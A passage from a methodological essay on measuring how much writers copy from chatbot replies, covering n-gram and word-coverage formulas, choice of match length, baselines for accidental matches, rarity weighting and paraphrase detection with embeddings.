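The third measure is the most likely source of values that are too high. Tabach says only that it uses a standard routine from Python's library, but the formula is the one in *difflib*, a Python module for comparing sequences. That routine has no minimum length for a match, so a single letter can count. According to its documentation, the result may also depend on which text comes first. For example, "tide" and "diet" score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other.

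The same routine can also produce values that are too low. By default, in sequences of 200 or more items, it treats any item as junk if its repetitions make up more than 1% of the sequence. In a character-by-character comparison of English text, this applies to most common letters. In the Python bug report *difflib.SequenceMatcher not matching long sequences*, a user says the routine missed a large matching part of two long strings and that switching off this default seemed to solve the problem. Tabach does not say whether this default was on.

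If the routine is the one in *difflib*, r falls when a writer keeps the model's sentences but changes their order, contrary to Tabach's expectation that it would stay close to 1. That routine accepts only matches that come in the same order in both texts, so swapping the two halves of a 300-word reply lowers r to about 0.5. The three-word measure barely changes, because 296 of the 298 sequences still match.

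Comparing the submission with one reply at a time lowers the score. The text copied half from one draft and half from another gets only about 0.5. Tabach writes that the three-word measure picks up fragments the writer has combined from different responses, but the formula prevents this because it takes each reply separately. If the program first pooled the three-word sequences from both drafts, 296 of the 298 in a 300-word text would match, or 99%. One maximum therefore raises the score, while the other can keep it far below the pooled result, and readers can't tell from the final number which effect was larger.

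Welzel and Vincent keep their measures of AI influence separate instead of combining them into one score, so that they can test which measures a given form of assistance affects. Tabach's three measures would also be more informative if kept separate. For instance, high t and r with a low ℓ would suggest a copied text with scattered edits.

### What a report must state

To interpret an adoption score, readers need to know what the researcher counted and divided by, not just the name of the measure. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues call the n-gram share "Jaccard", and Tabach likens the three-word measure to a Jaccard score, but a Jaccard score divides by the combined n-grams of both texts, and neither formula does. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues also list the leakage check for OpenAI's GPT-3 as binary, whereas Singh and colleagues describe it as a flag in one passage and as a share of tokens in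 another.

A report should give the formula, the value of n and the unit (words, characters or a model's own tokens). It should say whether the program pools the replies or takes them one at a time, which side gets a word that lies in sequences credited to both, and whether a repeated sequence counts once or every time it occurs. Formulas written with sets, such as Tabach's first measure, count a story's refrain once, while a count of positions includes every repetition. If a score combines several values of n, the report should give the rule for combining them. As a robustness check, Jo and Raghavan compute a version that "aggregates" n from 1 to 10. This could mean an average of ten scores or a count of every word that matches at any length, and the second would depend entirely on single words.

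Publishing the program would settle most of these points. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues proposed shared scripts for measuring leaked test questions because they found that differences in method made developers' figures hard to compare. A few developers showed interest, but the scripts did not become widely used.

The most useful addition costs almost nothing: the raw number of attributed n-grams and the raw number of words they cover. From these, W and n, a reader can calculate both percentages. The two counts also reveal how many separate runs the writer copied, provided that the runs do not touch or overlap:

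number of runs = (words covered − attributed n-grams) / (n − 1)

For the story with ten replaced words, this gives (290 − 191) / 9 = 11 runs, with an average length of about 26 words. For the story with the 200-word block, it gives (200 − 191) / 9 = 1 run.

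## Choosing the length of the matching sequence

Neither formula sets the value of n. If n is small, ordinary phrases such as "at the end" will match even when the writer did not take them from the model. A large n almost eliminates these false matches but misses more reused text, because changing any word in a sequence removes the match.

### How fast edits break a copied text

Suppose a writer copies a whole text from a reply and then replaces each word with probability p, independently of the others. An n-gram still matches only if all n of its words are unchanged, so the expected n-gram share is

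(1 − p)ⁿ

Away from the ends of the text, the expected word coverage is

(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 + (n − 1)p)

| Words replaced | Words still the model's | n-gram share, n = 3 | n-gram share, n = 10 | Word coverage, n = 3 | Word coverage, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 94% | 87% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 87% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 72% | 30% |

Once the writer has replaced one word in five, ten-word sequences miss most of the copied text under both formulas.

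Heavier rewriting can leave only very short matches. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) discusses an extract from a student essay that shares no sequence longer than three words with either of two related essays. A search for ten-word sequences would find no matches in the extract, but Coulthard would still call it plagiarism if the rest of the essay were similar.

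### How fast word strings become unique

Coulthard, a forensic linguist, also collected evidence on the opposite risk, that two people produce the same words independently. In an English appeal case of 2003, the sentence "I asked her if I could carry her bags" appeared both in a suspect's disputed statement and in a police record of an interview. Coulthard entered longer and longer pieces of it into Google:

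| Words | String | Instances found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | I asked | 2,170,000 |
| 3 | I asked her | 284,000 |
| 4 | I asked her if | 86,000 |
| 5 | I asked her if I | 10,400 |
| 6 | I asked her if I could | 7,770 |
| 7 | I asked her if I could carry | 7 |
| 8 | I asked her if I could carry her | 4 |
| 9 | I asked her if I could carry her bags | 0 |

The length of a string is only a rough guide to how distinctive it is, because some added words reduce the number of instances much more than others. Adding "could" removes only a quarter of the instances, while adding "carry" removes more than 99.9% of them. The three words "if I could" had 2,370,000 instances on their own, but the five words "I picked something up like", from the same case, had one.

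Coulthard concludes that a single, fairly short string can be conclusive evidence of borrowing, but he calls this an extreme position and invites other researchers to measure its error rate. The website Forensic Linguistics Intelligence quotes a later statement by Coulthard and Alison Johnson that ten consecutive words have "a very high chance of being a unique occurrence". Jo and Raghavan use the same length for stories.

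To judge how much language models copy, researchers first need to know how often new human writing repeats sequences from a large collection of text. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared Wikipedia text with 103 million words of other Wikipedia articles. Only 6% of the two-word sequences and 31% of the three-word sequences in that text were new, meaning they had not occurred in those articles or earlier in the same text. Like other results from studies of language models, these percentages are averages over many sequences.

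In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) used a far larger collection of 334 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They compared it with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the collection was complete. In these newer texts, 5% of two-token sequences and 98% of ten-token sequences did not occur in the collection. The longest sequence ending at each position that did occur in the collection averaged 4.74 tokens. Ten tokens usually make slightly fewer than ten words, so a ten-word sequence should be new at least as often as a ten-token one.

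These studies support n = 10 as a safeguard against coincidental matches. If only about one ten-token sequence in fifty recurs anywhere in 334 billion tokens, very few should recur by chance in a chat of a few thousand words. The studies do not show how often three-word sequences match by chance in a chat. The 69% figure comes from a search through 103 million words. The rate in a single transcript must be much lower, but it depends on the transcript's length and topic.

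### Longer transcripts and narrower topics

Let M be the number of different n-grams in the model's replies, and let c be the probability that any one of them equals a given n-gram that the writer composed independently. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one accidental match is

1 − (1 − c)ᴹ

which is close to M × c when the result is small. Doubling the model's output then roughly doubles the share of accidental matches. Four replies of 300 words contain up to 1,192 different three-word sequences, and 15 replies, the most that Jo and Raghavan allowed, contain up to 4,470. The real increase is usually smaller because successive drafts repeat one another. Even so, the effect matters when a study relates a three-word score to the number of prompts, as Jo and Raghavan do.

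A word sequence tends to occur more often in a larger collection of text. *Koala* (Vu, He and colleagues, 2023) counts how often parts of the phrase "plastic bags floating in the ocean" occur in several collections. "Floating in the ocean" occurs 19 times in a collection of books and 2,078 times in a collection of Reddit posts that is about 93 times as large. The longer sequence "bags floating in the ocean" occurs 0 times in the books and 9 times in the Reddit posts.

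Subject matter can affect how often a sequence occurs more than the size of the collection does. In the same counts, "in the ocean" occurs 2,513 times in film and television subtitles but 1,588 times in a collection of patent texts more than four times as large. A shared topic raises c in the formula. A writer and a chatbot working on the same story share its characters, setting and plot, so their texts are much more alike than two random web pages.

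The pitch experiment had an even narrower topic. All 400 participants described a digital camera from the same short list of features, including battery life, colours and 5× optical zoom. There are only a few natural ways to write "30 frames per second", so some three-word matches are likely even between people who never saw each other's text.

When matching single words (n = 1), most of the overlap comes from the topic. Welzel and Vincent measured how much vocabulary participants' answers shared with an AI suggestion. The average was 0.093 when participants had not seen the suggestion and 0.108 when they had.

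### Ten words for stories, three for pitches

Jo and Raghavan used n = 10 for stories of 250 to 350 words and n = 3 for pitches of 100 to 125 words. They explain that a ten-word sequence would span nearly 10% of a pitch, so minor changes could hide a large amount of reused text. A three-word sequence spans about 3% of a pitch, roughly the same proportion as a ten-word sequence in a story.

Using a smaller n for the shorter text makes the two scores similarly sensitive to a single edit. In the copied 300-word story, with n = 10, each replaced word lowered the n-gram share by 3.4 percentage points. In a copied 110-word pitch, replacing one word lowers the share by 2.8 points (3/108) with n = 3 and by 9.9 points (10/101) with n = 10.

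The same rate of editing lowers the score more when n is larger. If a writer copies everything and then replaces each word with probability p, the expected n-gram share is (1 − p)ⁿ, regardless of the text's length. With one word in ten replaced at random, a story scores about 35% with n = 10 and a pitch about 73% with n = 3, although both texts are still 90% the model's. Jo and Raghavan report much higher adoption for pitches than for stories, and some of that difference may come from the change in n. When they recalculated the pitch scores with n = 10, the scores fell, as they expected.

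The expected share of accidental matches is the same for a shorter text. A pitch contains fewer three-word sequences than a story, so it will have fewer accidental matches in total, but the score divides by that smaller number of sequences. The share depends on the length of the replies and how close their topic is to the writer's. The camera task made the topic narrower at the same time as the researchers made n smaller.

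Word coverage would remove much of the original problem, because the same edit to the pitch then lowers the score by only 0.9 points, whether n is 3 or 10. A researcher could keep n = 10 for both tasks, at least for lightly edited texts.

### Lengths chosen for other purposes

Researchers who look for other kinds of copying use a wide range of lengths, measured in words, tokens or characters.

| Length | Where it was used | What it was meant to catch |
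|---|---|---|
| 3 words | Tabach, on opinion pieces of 200 to 400 words | Short phrases from a chatbot's replies |
| 8 tokens | Google's PaLM, according to Singh and colleagues | Test questions that mostly occur in the training data |
| 8 to 13, depending on the test | OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Singh and colleagues | Test questions that occur at least partly in the training data |
| 50 characters, or about nine words | *Infini-gram mini* | Test questions in very large collections of web text |
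| 100 words or more | McCoy and colleagues | Long passages that a model reproduces from its training data |

Tabach uses three-word sequences and Jo and Raghavan use ten-word ones, although Tabach's pieces are about as long as Jo and Raghavan's stories. The length of the text evidently doesn't determine the choice. A search for leaked test questions needs longer sequences than Tabach's because it covers billions of words, and most three-word sequences occur somewhere in that much text.

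The usual values of 8 to 13 are not proven to be the best even for that purpose. Singh and colleagues compared 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens and found that for nearly all the benchmarks, values above 8 missed leaked questions that had improved a model's results. They did not test values below 8, so their result can't support a choice as low as 3. Even a 13-word match can be a stock phrase. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found a standard 14-word opening of a law-school admission question in a training collection.

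*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) comes closest to Jo and Raghavan's argument, concluding that a reasonable n depends on the length of the test items. A simple reason is that a ten-word test question cannot contain a 13-word sequence. This reason does not apply to a 100-word pitch, which has room for 91 ten-word sequences.

### What correlations between lengths can support

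Jo and Raghavan checked their choice by calculating the adoption score in several other ways, including with other values of n, with n from 1 to 10 combined, and with the sentence-level embedding measure. In the story experiment, every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.94. In the pitch experiment, the correlations across values of n and with the embedding measure were at least 0.89. Jo and Raghavan infer that their conclusions do not depend on which measure they use. They repeated the pitch analyses with n = 10 and their main conclusions held, but they did not repeat the story analyses with the alternatives.

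High correlations are good evidence that the versions put writers in much the same order. They do not show that the versions agree on how much anyone copied, because a correlation does not change when every score is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. Take an invented case in which

3-gram score = 0.3 + 0.7 × 10-gram score

The 3-gram and 10-gram scores have a correlation of exactly 1, but the 3-gram score is higher unless both are 1. A writer with a 10-gram score of 0 has a 3-gram score of 0.30, and one with 0.10 has 0.37. This would happen if matching at both lengths found all the copied text and 30% of the writer's own three-word sequences also matched by accident.

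In this case, the same writers fall above the median at both lengths, so a comparison of high and low adopters would give the same result. Jo and Raghavan rely mainly on comparisons of this kind, for which their check is appropriate. But a statement such as "this writer took 37% of the text from the model" would be wrong. Differences between groups also depend on the length. A gap of 0.20 in the 10-gram score becomes 0.14 in the 3-gram score.

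Correlation can also overstate how well two measures agree on the order of writers. Jo and Raghavan found that most writers either relied heavily on the model's text or used very little of it. Suppose that half of a group are light adopters, who score 0 or 0.2 on each of two measures, and half are heavy adopters, who score 0.8 or 1, and that each score is picked independently at random from the two values. The measures then agree only on who is a light or heavy adopter, yet their ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.94 and their rank correlation is 0.80. Jo and Raghavan use the symbol ρ without saying which kind they calculated. Separate correlations for light and heavy adopters would be more informative than either.

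### Setting n with texts of known origin

A better way to choose n is to plot the score at every length from 1 to about 15. McCoy et al. and Merrill et al. plot similar curves for the novelty of text. The adoption score stays at 1 for a text copied without changes. For a text with no copying, it should start high and drop to nearly 0 within the first few lengths. For a partly copied text, it typically falls steeply as accidental matches disappear, then more slowly as longer sequences include edited words. The point where the steep part ends is a reasonable first candidate for n.

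The curve can also show when the prompt check has failed. Without that check, the score cannot rise as n increases, because every long matching sequence contains shorter matching ones. If the curve rises, the check must be subtracting less from the score at greater lengths, as it did when the model polished the writer's sentence. No single n is reliable for such a text, and a researcher should compare the reply with the prompt word by word.

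A researcher can't tell the true share from the shape of a curve, so the final choice of length should be tested on texts whose origin is known. Jo and Raghavan's released data include 100 stories and 200 pitches that people wrote without a chatbot. A researcher could insert passages from the model's drafts into some of these texts, edit the passages to different degrees and record the origin of every word. The edits should resemble those of real writers, which the five-second snapshots show, because matching long sequences would seem more accurate than it is if the passages were left unedited.

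The next step is to compare the score with the true share at each n, separately for texts with little, moderate and heavy copying. An average over all the texts can hide errors, because accidental matches raise the score and edits lower it, so the two can cancel out. The following invented figures illustrate this for a writer who has replaced 5% of the copied words and whose own sequences match by accident 15% of the time with n = 3, 2% with n = 5 and never with n = 10.

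| True share of the model's words | n-gram share, n = 3 | n-gram share, n = 5 | n-gram share, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| 48% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 86% | 79% | 70% | 54% |

With n = 3, the score is nearly right for the middle text because two errors cancel out, but it is more than twice the true share for the lightly copied one. With n = 5, it is right for the lightly copied text and too low for the others. The best n therefore depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a writer copied anything needs an n large enough to produce almost no accidental matches, while estimating how much a heavy adopter copied requires a smaller n, or word coverage instead of the n-gram share.

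The researcher should then test the chosen length on texts that weren't used to choose it, and repeat the procedure for each new task, since topics and editing habits differ. Publishing the whole curve beside the chosen score would let readers see how much the result depends on n.

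## False attribution from common phrases and shared sources

An adoption score can attribute words to the model that the writer would have used anyway. These false matches have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

Stock phrases are the most familiar cause of false attribution. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for an abstract of a paper about poetry and AI. The abstract included the eight-word phrase "through a critical analysis of the relationship between", which also appears on a web page about family migration. A student could easily write the same phrase without having read either text.

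Other matches come from a source that the writer and the model both used. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years". One task asked them to judge a character's decision to wait for an old friend, using two details from the story. The AI suggestion for this task quotes several lines, including one that begins "Twenty years is a long time", but misquotes the end of that line. A participant who had never seen the suggestion could quote the line correctly, and the two texts would still share the line's first 12 words, which contain three ten-word sequences.

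Sometimes the task alone leads a person and a language model to the same wording. Jo and Raghavan noticed that their chatbot's full drafts were strikingly alike, and that stories often opened with "I woke up". Participants had loose constraints, such as writing in the first person or keeping the events within a single day, and someone working alone under those constraints could well choose the same opening.

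A larger n removes most stock phrases and most agreement of this last kind, but it removes few quotations, which can be as long as the source itself.

### The camera's specifications and the prompt check

In the product-pitch experiment, Jo and Raghavan gave participants the camera's specifications and scored the pitches with n = 3, so "5× optical zoom" is long enough to match. If a participant takes that phrase from the specifications and a model's reply also contains it, the result depends on how the model got the specification.

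| How the specification reached the model | Does the model get credit? |
|---|---|
| The participant put it in the prompt for the first matching reply | No |
| The participant put it in an earlier prompt, and the model first used it later | Yes |
| The software included it in hidden instructions | Yes |

Shared source text causes false attribution when it reaches the model through a participant's prompt or through hidden instructions. If it never reaches the model, there will usually be no match. Suppose a 110-word pitch repeats five specifications of four words each. They contain ten of its 108 three-word sequences, so the pitch could score 9% even if the participant copied nothing from the chatbot. Researchers can use the saved conversations to find which participants typed the specifications into a prompt, but they can check hidden instructions only if they logged those too.

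The first route still leaves a problem at the edges of phrases taken from the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists "5× optical zoom", and both the model's reply and an independently written pitch contain "with 5× optical zoom and". The prompt contains only the middle three-word sequence, "5× optical zoom". The other two, "with 5× optical" and "optical zoom and", are therefore attributed to the model, although the writer needed no help to put "with" and "and" around a product feature.

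### Long matches with little in them

In *Project Alexandria*, Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) turned the abstracts of scientific papers into structured lists of facts, then had a language model rebuild the abstracts from the lists. They read the passages in which the original and rebuilt text shared the most 11-word sequences. They suggest that most of the identical segments were "filler phrases common in scientific writing". But an appendix with examples describes the shared segments as mostly scientific jargon or references to particular issues, which depend more on the topic than filler phrases do.

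The two sets of texts were not independent, because the lists came from the original abstracts and may have kept some of their phrasing. The result shows that a long match can contain nothing distinctive, but it can't be used to estimate how often two people would independently write the same 11 words.

In 2023, the developers of a coding model checked for leaked test questions by searching about 880,000 training exercises for 13-word sequences that also occurred in a set of 164 test questions. Four questions had matches, and all were false alarms. In one case, the exercise and the test question use the same words to define the frequency of an integer as the number of times it appears in a list, but they require different calculations. There are few natural ways to write that definition, so two people could write the same 13 words independently.

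All the matches were false, but they were rare. A search through 880,000 exercises found matches for only four questions. The proportion of matches that are false depends on how much real copying occurred. In the story experiment, nine in ten writers with a chatbot asked it for a full draft, so a ten-word match is probably real. Among people who only asked the chatbot for advice, matches would be fewer and a larger proportion would be accidental.

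### How much wording is already in circulation

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ordinary model output repeats existing text. The study gave chat models from 2024 a total of 3,696 everyday prompts across 15 tasks, such as writing a travel blog or a tutorial. For each answer, it calculated the share of characters in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in ten terabytes of web text. This is a form of word coverage with a minimum length of about nine words.

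The average overlap was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model, but it varied more by task. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27%, while half of the stories written for prompts from an online fiction forum had no matching string. News articles about events that could have been covered in the models' training data overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events. Some of the overlap therefore comes from memorized text, which a writer may also have read.

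Aerni and colleagues also collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had written for the same kinds of task. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three groups. The mean for film reviews was over 7%, mostly because some reviews were plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from reviews elsewhere. Anyone who uses human texts to estimate accidental matches should first check them for copying, because a few copied texts can raise the average considerably.

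If most people can write a story or an explanation without repeating 50 characters from ten terabytes of web text, they will very rarely repeat that much from a few chatbot replies by accident. The exceptions are texts that share a source or have a narrow topic. Familiar wording is also more common in model output than in human writing. Lu and colleagues measured how much of a text is not part of any sequence found on the web, using a range of minimum sequence lengths. Professional writers scored 66.2% higher on average than language models, so a person who uses a stock phrase is probably more likely to match a chatbot's reply than another person's text.

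### Scoring texts against replies their writers never saw

A baseline score gives the rate of accidental matches in a particular writing task, which none of these web searches does. To calculate it, researchers take texts whose writers never saw the model's replies, compare them with those replies in the same way as the other texts, and average the results. These writers couldn't have copied the replies, so the average estimates the combined effect of stock phrases, shared sources and obvious wording.

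Welzel and Vincent built such a baseline into their experiment. Each of the 47 participants completed two tasks about the O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analytical task they evaluated Bob's decision, and in the creative task they rewrote the final scene from the point of view of his friend Jimmy. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with help. The suggestion for the analytical task was a complete answer, and the one for the creative task was a five-point outline with a note on what to focus on. Everyone who received help with a task saw the same suggestion, so the researchers could also score the unaided responses against it to get what they call a "counterfactual baseline".

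Their measure of shared wording was a Jaccard score on sets of single words.

| Task | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Analytical, with a complete answer | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.003 |
| Creative, with an outline | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.582 |

Writers who had never seen the suggestion reached 86% of the aided score. The difference attributable to the suggestion is therefore only 0.015, and reading the full 0.108 as vocabulary picked up from the AI would greatly overstate its influence. The difference is borderline significant, and Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory. The difference comes almost entirely from the analytical task. The complete answer may have had more influence than the outline, or people may borrow more when writing analysis than fiction. The experiment can't separate these explanations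 because the type of help changed with the task.

The baseline mattered even more for the measure of similar meaning, which compares embeddings. Unaided responses scored 0.642 and aided ones 0.676, but the difference was not statistically significant. With aid, matches in sentiment rose from 0.040 to 0.092, and a measure of sentence structure from 0.025 to 0.042. Of the 47 participants, 37 said they had used the suggestion, but only ten of those mentioned its wording, which fits the small increase in shared words.

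These figures compare sets of single words, so they do not provide a baseline for n-gram scores. Such sets ignore word order and give "the", "Bob" and "friendship" the same weight as an unusual expression. Two people discussing the same story will share many words but far fewer three-word sequences, so a baseline for n = 3 should be lower and has to be measured separately.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used unrelated text as a baseline. They had language models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. To check for other copying, they removed every sequence that also occurred in the supplied abstract, then compared each generated paper with the body of its source and with the body of a different paper from the same collection. For each of the nine models, at most 0.52% of the 13-word sequences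 in the first drafts also occurred in the source. The papers by GPT models shared no 13-word sequences with the unrelated papers.

The longest shared passages were mostly reference-list entries, including one for a well-known 2016 paper with its full proceedings title. An unrelated paper is a good control for a field's stock phrases, but a weaker one for sources that two papers share because of their topic, since the unrelated paper may cite different work. A baseline from other people doing the same task controls for both.

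Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models sets of three Amazon reviews by the same person and asked for a new review in that person's style. As a baseline for how often people repeat themselves, they compared three reviews by each of 100 reviewers with three others by the same reviewer, and found 58 exact sentence matches. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews had 743 exact matches with the reviews it was given, and still had 690 when the prompt strongly discouraged copying. GPT 5.2's reviews had only two or three, fewer than the human baseline. For an adoption score, the baseline must come from different people, but it can also show when overlap is unusually high or low.

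Jo and Raghavan's experiments provide data for baselines in both tasks. Researchers could score the 200 unaided pitches against other participants' conversations with the chatbot. Everyone described the same camera, so some matches would come from the specifications and the narrow topic. The comparison should use the same prompt check and conversations of typical length, because longer ones produce more accidental matches.

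The same method would give too low a baseline for stories, because the chatbot text written for someone else is about different characters and events. For a closer comparison, the researchers could give the model an unaided writer's outline, ask for a draft, and compare that draft with the writer's own story.

### Correcting a score for its baseline

Suppose a writer copied a share a of a text, and every copied sequence matches. The writer composed the remaining share, 1 − a, and a proportion b of it matches by accident. The observed score s is then

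s = a + (1 − a)b

Subtracting b from both sides gives s − b = a(1 − b), so the share that the writer copied is

a = (s − b) / (1 − b)

With an observed score of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.20, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50. If the writer copied half the text, all of that half matches, and a fifth of the other half matches by accident, which adds 0.10 and gives the observed 0.60. Subtracting the baseline alone would give 0.40, which is too low because it also deducts accidental matches from the copied half, where every match is real.

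The formula assumes that people's own sentences match equally often whether or not they have a chatbot, which may not be true. Reading a draft can draw a writer towards its subject and vocabulary, which would raise the rate. A writer may also copy the conventional passages and compose only the unusual ones, which would lower it. If the true rate in the writer's own passages were 0.30, a score of 0.60 would mean that 43% of the text was copied. With a rate of 0.05, the same score would mean 58%.

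The formula also assumes that edits haven't broken up any copied sequences. If only a proportion r of them still match, the denominator becomes r − b. With r = 0.80 in the same example, the copied share is 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%. Because edits lower the score, correcting only for accidental matches can make it less accurate.

Errors in the baseline matter most for people who copied little. If b is 0.25 instead of 0.20, the corrected value falls from 0.875 to 0.867 for a writer who scores 0.90, but from 0.06 to zero for one who scores 0.25. Some writers will score below the average baseline and get a negative corrected value. For example, a score of 0.12 becomes −0.10 when b is 0.20. Nobody can copy a negative share, but researchers should keep these values when averaging a group because replacing them with zeros would raise the mean.

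The correction works for an n-gram share, where s and b are both proportions of a text's sequences. It doesn't work for Welzel and Vincent's Jaccard scores, which divide by the combined vocabulary of two texts.

### Giving rare sequences more weight

A baseline corrects the total but doesn't identify which matches are accidental. Weighting by rarity is meant to do this by giving less credit for sequences that occur in many other texts. Aerni and colleagues found two strings in model output that length alone can't separate, since both are about 50 characters long. "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is a generic phrase, while "they had to be very careful not to let the German" appears on only a handful of web pages.

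A simple weight for a sequence that occurs in d of the N documents in a large collection is log(N / d). The weighted score is then

total weight of the attributed n-grams / total weight of all n-grams

A text might contain 100 sequences, of which 20 are stock phrases that match the model's output by accident and 80 are the writer's own. In a collection of a million documents, each stock phrase occurs in 10,000 and each of the writer's sequences in ten. If a sequence's weight is log10(total documents / documents containing it), each stock phrase has a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 5. The ordinary score is 20%, but the weighted score is 40/440, or about 9%.

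Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes infini-gram, a search engine that can supply these counts. Infini-gram also powers OlmoTrace, a tool that links the output of Ai2's Olmo models to matching passages in their training data. A sequence that never occurs in the collection has d = 0, so it needs a separate rule, which is usually to give it the maximum weight. Weighting is therefore mainly useful for short sequences. It has little effect when n = 10, because nearly all sequences of that length in new writing are absent from even a very large collection.

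Weighting can also undercount real copying. Suppose a writer takes half of a text from the model. If the copied sequences have a weight of 2 because the model's prose is plain, and the writer's own sequences have a weight of 5, the weighted score is 29% instead of 50%. One of the exact matches in Gupta and Ishihara's examples is "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". Thousands of customers could have written that sentence, but a model can still copy it from a particular review.

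Rarity also does not show where a phrase came from. Ai2 reports on a study of self-published bestsellers that counted only expressions found in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. This filter excludes lines such as "her heart skipped a beat". The remaining expressions still covered 37.2% of the text in books with no detected AI writing, compared with 41.6% in books with a substantial amount of it. Because rare wording is common in popular fiction even without detected AI text, a score that weights matches by rarity needs its own baseline. Quotations from an assigned reading are a bigger problem, because they may be rare everywhere else and weighting would then give a false match more influence.

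### Removing the text of the brief

Researchers can correct directly for shared sources by removing every sequence that occurs in the brief, the assigned reading or the product facts. They must remove these sequences from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose someone copies a whole pitch from the model, and 20 of its 108 three-word sequences also occur in the specifications. The score is 88/108, or 81%, if researchers remove those 20 from only the numerator, and 88/88, or 100%, if they remove them from both.

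Removing sequences that also appear in the shared source can still discard wording that the writer took from the model. For example, if a writer pastes in a model's sentence about a product feature, removal discards the feature's name even though the writer copied it. The loss grows with the length of the source. A short story of several thousand words contains thousands of three-word sequences, many of them ordinary, and deleting them all would leave gaps throughout a copied answer. Long sequences are safer to remove because an answer will rarely share them with the story unless it quotes the story.

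A filter meant to exclude text copied from a source can miss near-copies. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that some of GPT-4o's slightly higher overlap came from the abstracts it had been given. Their filter didn't recognise the copied wording because line breaks and hyphenation in the PDF text had altered it.

Aerni and colleagues use a more gradual method, subtracting from each matching string the length of the longest stretch it shares with the prompt. A 60-character string with 20 characters from the prompt counts as 40, which is below their minimum of 50. With a minimum of three words, the same method would exclude "with 5× optical zoom and", because three of its five words come from the prompt and the remaining two are too few to count. However, the method also ignores short additions that the model did supply.

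Researchers should save the removed matches, because reuse of a source can itself be a finding, as it was for the assigned readings in *Who Thinks First?*. They also have to recalculate the baseline after the removal. Suppose half of a text is copied, and removing matches from the brief lowers the baseline from 0.20 to 0.12 and the observed score from 0.60 to 0.56. The correction with the new baseline gives 0.44 / 0.88 = 0.50, which is the correct share. Using the old baseline would give 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45, because it subtracts the matches from the brief twice.

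## Reuse that exact matching misses, and what writing logs reveal

Missed reuse makes an adoption score too low, just as accidental matches make it too high. A baseline score can't correct for missed reuse, because it only measures how much text matches when nobody has copied anything.

Some reuse leaves few or no identical sequences. If a reply contains "The lamp went out just before the storm reached the harbour" and the writer changes it to "Moments before the storm hit the harbour, the lamp died", the only three-word sequence they share is "before the storm". If a writer gets a draft in Spanish and translates it into English by hand, the two texts will share little beyond names and numbers. A writer can also take a plot or an argument from the chatbot without any two sentences being alike. Text from a second chatbot won't match either, unless the saved conversation happens to contain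 the same words.

### A borrowed argument in new words

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* includes a well-documented case. Each of its 393 participants played a city council member and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. P31 had written only arguments against the offer before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept it. The reply listed advantages, including an end to the city's obligations and possible savings. P31 then added a 29-word sentence that made both points.

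The longest word sequence this sentence shares with the published part of the reply is "a clear end to ongoing". Three of the sentence's 27 three-word sequences (11%) match, and none of its ten-word sequences do. P31 said afterwards that the aim had been to strengthen the essay with the chatbot's output, so an adoption score would miss most of the reliance on the chatbot that P31 acknowledged.

Jo and Raghavan also found evidence of this kind of borrowing across a whole group, by measuring how similar the stories in each group were to one another. The chatbot's first drafts were much more alike in wording than the stories of unaided writers. By the final submission this difference had almost disappeared, but the chatbot group's stories were still more alike when compared by embeddings. They infer that people changed the wording and kept more of the narrative structure and style.

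A writer with a low score has not necessarily borrowed a plot from the model. Stories by writers with below-median adoption scores were generally as varied as those by people who had no chatbot. If many of the low-scoring writers had taken their plots from the same model, their stories should have been more alike, although a modest effect would be hard to detect in a group of about 50.

### Comparing sentences by meaning

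Jo and Raghavan's embedding-based score is meant to catch paraphrase. It compares two sentences by the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as the directions diverge. The method follows the same steps as the n-gram rule but compares sentences instead of n-grams. For each sentence of the submission, the program finds the earliest reply containing a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.85, then applies the same threshold to the prompt for that reply. If the reply meets the threshold and the prompt does not, the program credits the model with every word of the submitted sentence. The score is the number of credited words divided by the length of the submission.

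Here is an invented submission of 60 words:

| Sentence of the submission | Words | First reply at 0.85 or above | Similarity to its prompt | Words credited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the first reply | 12 | first (1.00) | 0.30 | 12 |
| Reworded from the first reply | 18 | first (0.88) | 0.41 | 18 |
| Written by the writer, then polished in the second reply | 20 | second (0.95) | 0.93 | 0 |
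| Loosely based on the second reply | 10 | none (0.83 at most) | – | 0 |

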